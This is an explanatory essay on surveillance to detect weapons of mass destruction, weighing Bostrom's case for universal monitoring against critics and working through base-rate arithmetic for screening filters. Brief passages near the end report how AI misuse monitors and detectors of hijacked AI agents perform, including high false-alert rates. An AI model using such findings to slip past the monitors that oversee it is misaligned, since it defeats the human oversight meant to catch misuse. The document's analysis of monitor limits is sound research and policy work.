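# Surveillance to detect weapons of mass destruction, and public trust in democracies

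## What is monitored, by whom, and what public trust means

Surveillance to detect weapons of mass destruction is the monitoring of states, companies and individuals for signs that somebody is making, buying or planning to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Democratic governments do some of this themselves and some through international inspectorates, and they leave a growing share to private firms, including companies that make DNA to order and companies that run AI models. Nearly all the people whose cargo, purchases or messages are checked have nothing to do with weapons. They can see very little of the monitoring, so they mostly have to take it on trust. Scholars were slow to ask whether they should. In *Transnational Governance and Democratic Legitimacy*, the political scientist Peter van Ham (2014) found that hardly anyone working on these weapons had raised democratic legitimacy,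 which tended to come second to security.

### Weapons and the traces they leave

The UN's definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when a commission listed "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and included any weapons developed later with comparable destructive effect. Officials were still quoting this definition in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

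Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or of the means to make them, to new states or groups. Those means are often dual use, meaning they also have peaceful uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Because possessing them proves little, an investigator has to find out what the owner intends, and the evidence for that is mostly in things people regard as private, such as their correspondence or their reasons for buying.

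Nuclear work is the easiest to detect. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) examines each step of the fuel cycle for a detectable signature, from mining through enrichment and reactors to the storage of spent fuel. Two steps matter most when a state takes them in secret: enriching uranium, and producing plutonium in a reactor and then separating it out. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside and just outside a plant, and a laboratory can tell from the swipes how far the operator has enriched the uranium. Detectors at a gate or a port can pick up the radiation from nuclear material, and a test explosion shakes the ground.

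Chemical weapons leave less evidence to monitor. Van Ham points out that a crude one needs only basic chemicals that anyone can get. The useful evidence is therefore often a purchase in an unusual quantity, or by a buyer with no obvious use for the chemicals. Biological work can be even smaller in scale, because a living agent multiplies and the maker needs very little to start. It may leave a record of an order for equipment, a microbial strain, or custom DNA, which a company makes from a sequence the customer sends.

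All of these projects involve people writing to each other and looking things up, and some involve computing. A cloud provider sees an account, a payment and hours of processor time. An AI company can often see much more, because its users type their questions in full.

The traces become fainter and more ordinary as this list moves from reactors to chat messages, and more innocent people leave the same ones. Very few people own a centrifuge hall, but many order DNA, and hundreds of millions ask AI models questions.

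### Who watches whom

| Who watches | Whom | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States | Nuclear material and sites, through accounts, seals, cameras and swipe samples |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | States and their chemical industries | Weapons stocks and industrial plants, through visits |
| National licensing offices, which co-ordinate in clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group | Exporters and their foreign buyers | Sales of dual-use goods |
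| Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement among more than 100 countries | Shippers | Suspicious cargo in transit |
| City, port and border authorities | Anyone who passes | Radiation, and pathogens in the air |
| Intelligence agencies | Residents and foreigners | Communications and large personal datasets |
| DNA synthesis companies | Customers | The sequence in the order and the identity of the buyer |
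| AI companies | Users | Messages, which a classifier (a program that sorts content into allowed or flagged) checks for weapons work |

The monitored parties in this table have consented to very different degrees. A state can bargain over the terms of a treaty before it signs and inspectors arrive. A customer accepts terms of service, probably without reading them. Somebody who walks past a sensor or makes a phone call has consented to monitoring only in the weak sense of living under a government that passed a law allowing it.

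Openness also varies. Van Ham considers the chemical weapons inspectorate highly transparent because diplomats, academics and campaigners attend its review sessions. The Australia Group, by contrast, meets privately in Paris each year to compare export lists and exchange intelligence.

### From state programmes to individuals

Until the 1990s, monitoring focused mainly on governments, and mainly on what they chose to declare. That approach failed in Iraq, which pursued an undeclared nuclear weapons programme while under IAEA safeguards the whole time. The programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and has them look for undeclared work too. More than 135 states have signed one, according to the National Academies.

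On 20 March 1995 the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The arms-control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The sect had also tried to develop biological weapons, and persisted despite repeated failures. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, describes its biological programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a state.

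The former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led a study of several years on why Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons worked when its biological weapons did not, published as Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), *Aum Shinrikyo*. CNAS's news item *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said at the launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology takes a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". If he is right, the need for practical skill has protected the public at least as well as any surveillance system has.

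According to the official account, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from somebody with that skill. They killed five people and sickened 17. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. No court ever tested that conclusion, because Ivins took his own life before prosecutors could file the charges that the FBI says they were preparing. If it is correct, it poses a problem for anyone designing a monitoring system, because Ivins had legitimate reasons to handle anthrax and would have passed a check on his suitability to do so.

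Governments then extended international law to cover the threat from individuals. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* named the risk that "non-State actors", meaning any individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, might acquire or use these weapons. It requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws against proliferation, which in practice means supervising laboratories, exporters and scientists at home. Some lawyers doubted that the Council could legislate for the whole world in this way, but Van Ham thinks the doubts faded quickly.

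An AI model that can answer a novice's questions, work out why a culture died and suggest what to try next might supply some of the skill that Aum's biologists lacked. People disagree about how much of a bench scientist's practical skill a chatbot can teach, but the leading developers take the possibility seriously enough to monitor their users for attempts to get this kind of help.

Looking for individuals also changes how monitoring is done. Targeted monitoring means watching particular people, sites or transactions for a stated reason, as when a customs officer opens a crate because the buyer's name is on a list. Bulk monitoring means collecting or scanning the data of many people, nearly all of them under no suspicion. If the next attacker could be any competent biology graduate, there may be no list to start from, which is largely why there is pressure to use bulk methods. The philosopher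 Nick Bostrom has taken this reasoning to its extreme in an argument for watching everybody. The rarer the culprits are, the larger the share of alarms that will concern innocent people.

Bulk systems raise two further concerns. Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. A government might build a register of chemical buyers to stop nerve agents, then use it in drug cases, and a few years later open it to the tax office. A chilling effect is people's avoidance of lawful activity because they may be watched. For example, a student might drop a thesis on the history of sarin because she doesn't want to search for the word online. Function creep tends to leave records, but the student's decision leaves none, so researchers have to look for such cases to count them.

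### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person trusted, and either can exist without the other. To trust somebody is to rely on their competence and willingness while accepting that they may let you down. Past some point, the more you monitor and constrain them, the less you are trusting them. A government that scans everyone's messages has to that extent stopped trusting its citizens. Citizens who insist on judges, logs and auditors have likewise stopped relying on trust alone, which seems sensible when a surveillance agency works in secret.

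Philosophers mostly write about trust between people. For institutions, Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas (2025) borrow a plainer definition in *Trust without knowledge?*: "positive expectations that the institution will appropriately fulfil its functions". The public can hardly ever check whether a secret agency does this, so trust here means people's willingness to rely on the agency anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its people believed it was. In the normative sense, power is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. The normative meaning is more useful for surveillance, and a workable standard is that the law grants and limits the power, someone independent oversees it, and those affected can challenge it. By Weber's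 definition, an agency could become legitimate simply by being popular, and it would be hard to call it illegitimate even if it broke the law.

On 30 January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against Britain's intelligence services, ruled against MI5, the domestic security service, in *Liberty, Privacy International* (2023). The case concerned bulk data gathered for national security in general, with no special connection to weapons. MI5 had kept some of the data for longer than the law allowed because it lacked a proper system of review and deletion. It accepted that it had known since May 2016 of a very high risk that it was breaking the law. It should have told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees such powers, that year, but the commissioner did not hear of it until February 2019. Meanwhile the Home Office kept approving bulk warrants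 without making "adequate enquiries", according to Reuters' *Britain unlawfully issued surveillance warrants for nearly five years* (2023).

The judges called this a "widespread corporate failure". They also found that MI5 had been entitled to obtain the material, that it had kept only a small proportion too long, and that there was no evidence of harm to any individual. They refused to quash the warrants or order the data destroyed, saying either step would badly damage national security.

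Less than five months later, in June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 British adults for Hiscoke and colleagues. Just under 60 per cent expressed high or moderate trust in the intelligence agencies, and only 6.4 per cent had no trust at all. Official figures from about the same time put trust in the UK government at 27 per cent. Only 10 to 13 per cent of respondents claimed in-depth knowledge of the agencies. About 29 per cent said incorrectly that the foreign intelligence service, MI6, may break into private property in Britain, while 23 per cent said correctly that it may not.

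People therefore trusted the agencies at a time when one of them, MI5, had fallen short of being trustworthy for years, according to a court's findings. We cannot conclude from this that the public forgave MI5, because the questionnaire covered the agencies in general and the published results do not show how many respondents had heard of the ruling. Some of the 60 per cent may also have felt something weaker than trust. Hiscoke and colleagues cite focus groups in which people seemed resigned to surveillance and felt they had no power over it and no alternative, but they leave open how far that explains their own results.

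The case is mixed on legitimacy. Officials obtained warrants unlawfully, which counts heavily against them, but two campaign groups were able to take a secret service to court and win a public judgment. The tribunal thought events from 2019 onwards showed that oversight was effective, though that oversight began only after the commissioner was told, more than two and a half years after MI5 knew of the risk.

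Distrust, too, can be independent of how the agencies behave. Nearly 40 per cent of Scottish National Party supporters in the same survey had little or no trust in the agencies, which work under the same laws whoever a person votes for.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what people would have reason to accept if certain premises held, but not whether they do accept it. Arithmetic can give the number of innocent people a system will flag, but not how they or their neighbours will react. The record of a working system helps show whether it is trustworthy, since it contains the catches, the misses and the abuses, but the agencies decide how much of it to publish. Court rulings are the best available evidence on legality, and judges sometimes see secret papers. However, courts rule only on disputes that somebody manages to bring, and the MI5 case suggests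 that a damning ruling may coexist with high public trust. An engineering demonstration can prove that a machine checks for a weapon without revealing anything else, but members of the public who cannot follow the proof have to trust the engineers.

Surveys measure the trust that people report, but they are poor at separating confidence from resignation. A single survey also cannot establish causes. Hiscoke and colleagues found that people who knew more about the agencies trusted them more, but could not tell whether the knowledge led to the trust or the trust to the knowledge. Experiments that randomly vary the description of a programme can identify causes, though the programmes are usually hypothetical. Records of behaviour, such as what people search for before and after a leak, show what people do rather than what they say, but someone who carries on as before may be trusting, indifferent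 or unaware. Most studies of these three kinds concern counter-terrorism, policing or public health. Very few cover the detection of weapons of mass destruction, where opinion may well differ because the feared event is so much worse and almost nobody has lived through one.

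## The argument for universal surveillance and the objections to it

Bostrom makes the fullest argument for universal surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early version of the worry behind this argument in a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom defined the worry more exactly and drew a conclusion about policing from it. His argument depends on its premises, because he offers no data on how surveillance systems perform or what the public thinks of them.

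### From the urn of inventions to preventive policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's example of luck is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines an "easy nukes" world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. If Szilard asks other physicists to keep quiet without saying why, few will listen, but if he explains, he spreads the secret. The government can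 close the physics departments, but the expelled students will try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad will find the method anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the destruction of a few cities might create the political will to confiscate glass and batteries, and enforcing this would take paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilisation's devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the world's people dead, or world output cut by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the present world, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small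 groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Nothing reliably makes states co-operate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Bostrom describes several ways a world can be vulnerable, and watching individuals is central to addressing only one of them. In this "Type-1" case, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people willing to cause it do so. The danger depends on how much damage they can do as well as how easily they can do it. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably would not last long. Bostrom thinks stronger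 domestic surveillance could easily make things worse when the danger comes from states that gain by striking first.

Bostrom argues for surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Dangerous knowledge leaks, or somebody rediscovers it. Controls on materials are useless if the materials are already everywhere, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need thousands of willing users to devastate civilisation or just one. If the possible numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over, say, four powers of ten, halving the residual covers only about 7.5 per cent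 of that range, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, and 0.3 divided by 4 is 0.075.

That leaves what he calls preventive policing, good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, together with global governance strong enough to make every state carry out such policing.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might look like with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom says he made the tag's name sound Orwellian on purpose. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes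 to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

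He writes that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. That would total roughly a trillion dollars a year. The US$140 figure is a supposition, and he does not itemise it, but costs do seem to be falling. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI assists authoritarian practices, finds that AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires.

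A system like this would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

This makes public consent awkward. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support even locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. (How many innocent people a real system would flag depends on how rare the threats are.) He doubts that the will to act would ever appear without such a disaster first. So the public would have to accept the system before the event most likely to persuade them to. His forecast is also about frightened people, who may put up with a measure without trusting the officials who run it.

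The argument also leaves little room for national democracy. If one release of a germ could kill billions, every state would need continuous surveillance. Bostrom writes that a country that declined because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", however well it governed itself otherwise. He adds that his argument supports a global power able to prevent devastation, but that this power need not be able to do so by "fully legitimate means". Anyone who also wants the surveillance to be legitimate will need a separate argument for that.

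### What Bostrom recommends and what he only analyses

Critics often take Bostrom's analysis of universal surveillance as a proposal. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok reads Bostrom as arguing for strict political control. Readers who defended Bostrom replied that he analyses such control without advocating it. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was loose but maintained his main objection, that a panopticon would do more harm than good even by the standards of someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe.

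Bostrom's text mostly supports his defenders. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says his reflections give a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he expressly declines to say whether doing so would be desirable all things considered. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he told the TED conference that there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), otherwise a critical reply, also defends him on this point, noting that his measures become more severe as the threat grows.

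His practical suggestions are much more modest. He would start by tracking key biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories, and tightening biotech suppliers' checks on their customers. He also favours more background checks, better channels for whistleblowers, and having a small number of closely monitored companies do DNA synthesis.

Even so, the critics' reading has some basis in the text. The paper's policy summary states that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The paper develops the case for such a system at length but, by its own account, says almost nothing about the drawbacks because it considers them already well known. According to its conclusion, the modest measures protect against only some scenarios, and fundamental change may be the only general protection.

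### How many people would do it

It seems safe to assume that some people would want to use a black ball. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from doing so, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want a global catastrophe, and that only those who also have the knowledge and means to cause one matter. Disasters on this scale have not happened, so they must be harder to cause than they look, or the plotters must be less able than they look, or present precautions must work better than people think. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons fit the first two explanations.

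This is good evidence about the present, but Bostrom's claim concerns a future technology that needs little skill. In the worst versions, one competent person could use it to cause mass destruction. The objection gives reason to think such a technology is less likely to arrive soon, but it does not show that it will never arrive.

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that totalitarianism produces a significant share of the residual's members. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could start a vicious circle in which closer monitoring creates creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people, whose existence then seems to justify closer monitoring.

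Surveillance could plausibly radicalise people, but Ćirković's main illustration is fictional and he gives no figures for real attackers. By Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Doubling it should then raise the risk by about as much, so surveillance would have to radicalise people on a very large scale to cancel a real gain in safety. For the same reason, Ćirković's remedy of deradicalising people would probably lower the risk only slightly.

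### Whether defence or foresight could replace watching

Whether a technology is a black ball depends on the society that has it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a society with flame-retardant materials, fire engines and building codes. Good enough vaccines and masks might make an engineered pathogen less dangerous too, without surveillance. Bostrom himself wants governments to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

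Defensive technology has to work everywhere and all the time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes such technology as a hope that depends on it working in every relevant domain. A successful defence against germs would not protect against other weapons. A defence may not exist for every weapon, and Bostrom suspects there may be none against nuclear explosions.

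Ćirković would rather identify technologies that could destroy civilisation before anyone invents them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to show which lines of research lead to dangerous ones. Engineers already make partial maps for single industries. A good map would let governments monitor a few fields closely and leave everyone else alone. But it would also list ways to destroy civilisation, so somebody would have to keep it secret. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can add to the danger by producing hazardous information, and *Metatechnological mapping* does not address that problem.

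### Surveillance as the catastrophe

The most serious objection is that universal surveillance could be as bad as the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted at Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He thought that people who turn to world government for protection against catastrophe could be helping to bring about such a regime.

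In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) explains how such a regime might last. Past totalitarian states fell to foreign enemies, to resistance at home, or to the death or departure of a leader. Advanced AI could weaken all of these checks by giving one state overwhelming military superiority, exposing dissidents before they organise, and pursuing the dictator's aims after his death. Universal surveillance would provide much of what a state needs to expose dissidents that early. A world government, Bostrom's other remedy, would also remove the foreign enemies.

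Clare still considers stable totalitarianism unlikely, and a highly simplified calculation in the article puts the chance below 1 per cent. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus cites Clare's estimate of about 1 in 30,000 for a regime that controls the whole world indefinitely, but thinks a regime that controls a sizeable part of humanity's future is considerably more likely. Caplan's 5 per cent is 1,500 times Clare's 1 in 30,000, partly because it is for a regime that lasts a thousand years rather than indefinitely, but both numbers are personal judgements.

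Bostrom has several replies. Designers could require several independent parties to agree before the system works, and could give each official only the information they need, though whether engineers can build this is a technical question. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic. And some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if the alternative is devastation. He concedes that even a system on standby would be dangerous, and quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez, who warned that it would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* takes its title from the phrase for this danger, a police state that needs only somebody to turn the key. It asks who would regulate the regulators, since officially approved scientists can also be dangerous. If the official account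 of the anthrax letters is correct, one such scientist sent them.

Experience so far gives some support to both sides. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. He asks whether a surveillance system could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while it suppresses catastrophic risks. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* points out that authoritarian practices also occur outside authoritarian states, and its examples include American police departments that use software to predict crime. MI5's unlawful retention of bulk data partly supports each side, because safeguards failed for a long time but there was no proven harm to any individual.

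### The pull towards other uses

Function creep, usually a prediction about what later governments will do, is partly built into the case for this system. Bostrom says that at US$140 a head the panopticon would plausibly save money even ignoring the catastrophes it prevents, because it would be so useful for ordinary law enforcement. But his argument from vulnerability supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A government that kept to that limit would lose most of the savings. To get them, it would have to use freedom tags against theft and tax fraud, and it would probably soon use them against conduct about which citizens disagree.

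He lists the likely harms himself: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who felt permanently on the record might become guarded and conventional. However, he suggests that less crime could create a climate of trust in which people deal more freely with strangers. That may be so, but this trust would be between citizens, and the tag would leave them little need for it. He gives no reason to expect confidence in the officers to grow.

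### Watching the bottleneck

Narrow monitoring works when a weapon depends on something scarce. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, so inspectors can watch enrichment plants without monitoring everyone who studies physics. Much biological work still goes through suppliers of DNA, equipment and microbial strains, and checks at those suppliers affect customers without extending into their private lives. Narrow monitoring is also easier for a democracy to authorise and limit, because a law can name the materials, the people it covers and the reason. Bostrom sketches a reduced panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag, though its legitimacy would depend on how people were added to the list and how they could get themselves removed.

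He replies that bottlenecks may not last. Nobody could have controlled the ingredients in the "easy nukes" world, and he thinks the danger in biology is moving from physical samples to information and technology. Existing controls also leave gaps, because a determined person can look for a country with laxer rules. These are sound reasons to improve narrow monitoring and to watch for signs that a bottleneck is disappearing, but they do not show that one has disappeared.

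### Weighing two risks

The argument rests on comparing the chance of catastrophe with the chance that somebody abuses the power to watch. As an invented example, suppose the risk of Type-1 devastation over a century is 4 per cent, narrow monitoring would halve it, and universal surveillance would halve what remained. Watching everybody would then reduce the risk by one further percentage point. If lasting totalitarianism is exactly as bad as devastation, universal surveillance is worth having only if it adds less than one point to the chance of totalitarianism. This calculation leaves out the loss of privacy, which would be certain and immediate.

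If the risk starts at Clare's 1 in 30,000, the system could multiply it a hundredfold and add only about a third of a percentage point. An increase of just a quarter in Caplan's 5 per cent would add 1.25 points and tip the balance against the system. The comparison depends on how much surveillance would raise the risk, which neither of them estimated. The assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad is also doubtful, which favours the critics. Humanity might recover from devastation at Bostrom's threshold, which is well short of extinction, whereas Clare describes permanent totalitarianism as at least as bad as extinction. However, a society that had just lost several cities might quickly build a police state, so refusing to build the system now would not eliminate the risk of tyranny.

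The probability of catastrophe is also hard to estimate. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology that might ever exist. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire is unknown and seems impossible until chemists learn to start one, which burns everything. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be in danger without any sign of it.

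Nielsen concludes that universal surveillance is best considered only if the hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. That seems right on present evidence, and it favours narrow monitoring for now. Bostrom would answer that by the time anyone can see such a technology coming, it may be too late to build the system.

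## The arithmetic of searching for rare threats

Bostrom expected a frightened public to accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A filter that scans a whole population can easily flag ten thousand innocent people for every plotter, even if it is very rarely wrong about any one person, because almost everyone it scans is innocent.

### Bayes' formula

The sensitivity of a filter is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags. The base rate is the share of real cases among everyone it scans. An investigator looking at an alarm needs to know something else, which is the chance that this flagged person is a real case. Bayes' formula gives that chance. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then:

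chance that a flagged person is a real case = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The formula divides the share of the population who are real cases and get flagged by the share who get flagged for any reason.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, by the mathematician Marco Pollanen (2025), also gives the formula in terms of odds, which makes it easier to use. A flag multiplies the odds that somebody is a real case by the sensitivity (s) divided by the false positive rate (f). With a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it multiplies them by 950. That is strong evidence, but if the odds began at one in ten million, it raises them only to about one in ten thousand.

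### A worked example

Suppose an online service has 1 billion users, 100 of whom are plotting to make a weapon of mass destruction. (The numbers here are all invented.) A filter catches 95 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent users. Staff then give each flagged user a second, independent check, which catches 90 per cent of the plotters who reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent users who do.

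Alternatively, suppose the company has some good reason to scan only 100,000 of its users, and that 10 of the plotters are among them.

| Search | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, first filter | 95 | About 1 million | 1 in 10,500 |
| All users, both checks | About 86 | About 10,000 | 1 in 118 |
| Narrowed pool, first filter | About 9.5 | About 100 | 1 in 12 |
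| Narrowed pool, both checks | About 8.6 | About 1 | 9 in 10 |

Narrowing the pool multiplies the odds that a flagged user is a plotter by 1,000, while the second check multiplies them by 90. A single filter on all users would need a false positive rate of around one in 90 million to do as well as the narrowed search with both checks. But the narrowed search misses the 90 plotters outside the pool, so its value depends on how good the reason was for choosing that pool.

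### Choosing where to set the alarm

Most filters produce a score, and someone has to decide what score triggers an alarm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through this choice for a case close to weapons detection, the screening of staff at the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a lie detector more accurate than the research supports. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail the test. A higher threshold cuts the false alarms to 39, but then eight of the 10 spies pass. The committee found both results unacceptable.

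People who run AI monitoring face the same choice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that in practice the number of alarms staff can review determines the threshold. It also warns that test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a good test score is a poor guide to how many alarms will be real.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much rarity matters for programs that detect AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored 0.879 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2 per cent of the agents' runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1 per cent were attacks, only about one alert in 250 would be true. Weapons plotters are presumably a much smaller share of a chatbot's users than that.

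An overall score may not show that a system has a very high false positive rate. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models that look for disloyal employees in a simulated company. Two models earned the same overall score, but one had a false positive rate of 2.1 per cent and the other 81.3 per cent.

### Who ends up in the narrowed pool

Investigators can narrow the pool of people they test by waiting until they have evidence. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing on the Department of Energy's polygraph tests estimated that testing 20,000 employees would put about 3,000 innocent people under further review, and argued for using the polygraph only when investigators already had evidence about a particular person or group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), Congress told the department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of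 the 2003 findings, and the options in 2009 included more focused screening.

Evidence of that kind is a fair way to choose a pool because it concerns something people have done. Selecting by ethnic origin or religion would also narrow the pool, but it would put the whole burden of false alarms on one group. EU law forbids using such traits to screen air passengers, but the European Commission (2020) found that four member states had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into their own laws.

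The burden of false alarms can be unequal even when the rule mentions no group. Pollanen imagines two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. A system checks everyone against 100 indicators of suspicion and flags anybody who matches at least three. Each indicator has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching by accident in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2 per cent chance in the heavily watched one, because the police hold more data about the people there. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in the chance of an accidental match produces 23 times as many false alarms. A higher threshold for the second neighbourhood could equalise the numbers, but Pollanen thinks that would only write the inequality into the rules, and that the real remedy is to watch both places equally.

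### When a second check helps

European passenger screening uses two stages on a large scale, though it looks for terrorism and serious crime in general. Each country's passenger information unit compares airline bookings with police watch lists and with patterns typical of offenders, such as oddly long and expensive routes. The Commission reports that the automatic stage flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019. Staff reviewed these matches, discarded about four in five, and passed on the rest, 0.11 per cent of passengers, to the police and other authorities.

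Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, repeat a critics' estimate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU. By the Commission's figures, about 0.48 per cent of passengers were flagged by the machines and then dismissed by staff, nearly five times the 0.1 per cent that the critics assumed. The campaign group EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, argues that the Commission's earlier finding that five out of six matches were wrong proves the method unsuitable, while the Commission cites much the same numbers as proof that staff review protects people.

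In Germany the review removed far more matches. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 111,588 automatic matches for 2019, of which 1,960 remained after review. Many false matches came from similar names, and the airline data often lacked a date of birth. A clerk who can look up the date of birth settles such a case in moments, and the passenger never hears about it. The remaining matches may still include innocent people, and these figures don't show how many passengers turned out to be offenders.

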